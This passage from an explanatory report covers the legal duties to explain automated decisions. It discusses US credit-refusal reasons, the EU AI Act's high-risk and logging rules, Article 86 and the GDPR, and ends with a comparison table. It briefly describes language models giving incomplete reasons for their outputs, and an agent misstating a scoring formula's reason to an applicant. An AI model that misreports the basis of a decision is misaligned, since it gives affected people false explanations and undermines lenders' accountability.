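| Time in current job | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Payment history | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 48 | 60 | 73 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's largest gap is 6 points, for time in her job. Compared with all applicants, her largest gap is 10 points, for income. The main reason therefore depends on the comparison group, even though the lender knows exactly how its formula works. Choosing the foil for a "why" question raises the same problem.

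The variation suggested by the Court of Justice would instead tell her what change in her circumstances would have led to a different decision. If five years in the same job would have earned her 20 points instead of 8, the lender could say that she would have received the loan with five years of employment and everything else unchanged. That would help an applicant know how to succeed next time, but US law doesn't require it.

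A lender that let a language model decide loan applications would struggle to meet the US standard. Ablation can estimate how much each part of an application affected the probability of a refusal, but it can't identify which factors produced a particular refusal. The model's list of reasons might leave out a factor that mattered, as happened in the experiments with hints. A lender can avoid both problems by using a scoring formula to make the decision and the agent only to communicate it.

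### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes further duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists uses such as assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The list does not cover an agent that only answers questions about returns or one that only handles claims under a phone insurance policy, although the GDPR may still apply to the claims agent's decisions.

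High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and companies that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. These logs are meant for identifying risks and monitoring how the system operates, which can require much less detail than reconstructing a single answer.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duties and most other rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A lender's chat agent that assesses applicants must therefore identify itself as a machine now, but its logging duties don't begin until December 2027.

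According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the article gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation from the company that uses the system, not the company that built it. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A record can establish the role, for instance by showing that an employee followed a score the system produced. It is less clear whether the "main elements" are only the facts and rules that justify the decision or what actually determined it.

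It is also unclear when this right takes effect. The 2026 regulation did not change Article 86, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. On that reading, people can already use the right. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed to December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

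Under the amended rules, the Act generally applies to operators of a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers often replace the models behind service agents, and companies often rewrite the agents' instructions, but the regulation doesn't specify which of these changes would count as significant.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the GDPR covers fully automated decisions, Article 86 will probably matter most when an employee makes the final decision using the system's output.

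The duties differ in the kind of explanation they ask for, and in whether a company can supply it:

| Duty | Applies to | Asks for | Can a company supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a contract term, as Air Canada failed to do | Any dispute in which the company relies on the term | Justification | Yes, if it kept the version in force |
| Give access to personal data | Ordinary answers and serious decisions | Record | Yes, for data it still holds |
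| Disclose that the customer is talking to a machine | Most service agents | Notice only | Yes |
| Explain the logic under the GDPR | Automated decisions with serious effects | Causal explanation | Exactly for coded rules, only as a probability for a language model |
| Give reasons for refusing credit in the US | Credit refusals | The factors behind the decision, so largely a causal explanation | Yes for a scoring formula, not reliably for a language model |
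| Keep logs under the AI Act | High-risk systems | Record | Yes |
| Explain a decision under Article 86 | Most uses in Annex III, if the effects are serious | Record and justification, possibly also a causal explanation | The first two, and the third with the same limits as under the GDPR |

Even when a formula makes the decision, the agent can misstate the reason for it. If the scoring system returns "time in current job" as the reason and the agent tells the applicant that her income was too low, she gets a false explanation of a decision the lender could have explained correctly. The lender can prevent this by sending the reasons as prepared text and storing the message she received with the formula's output.
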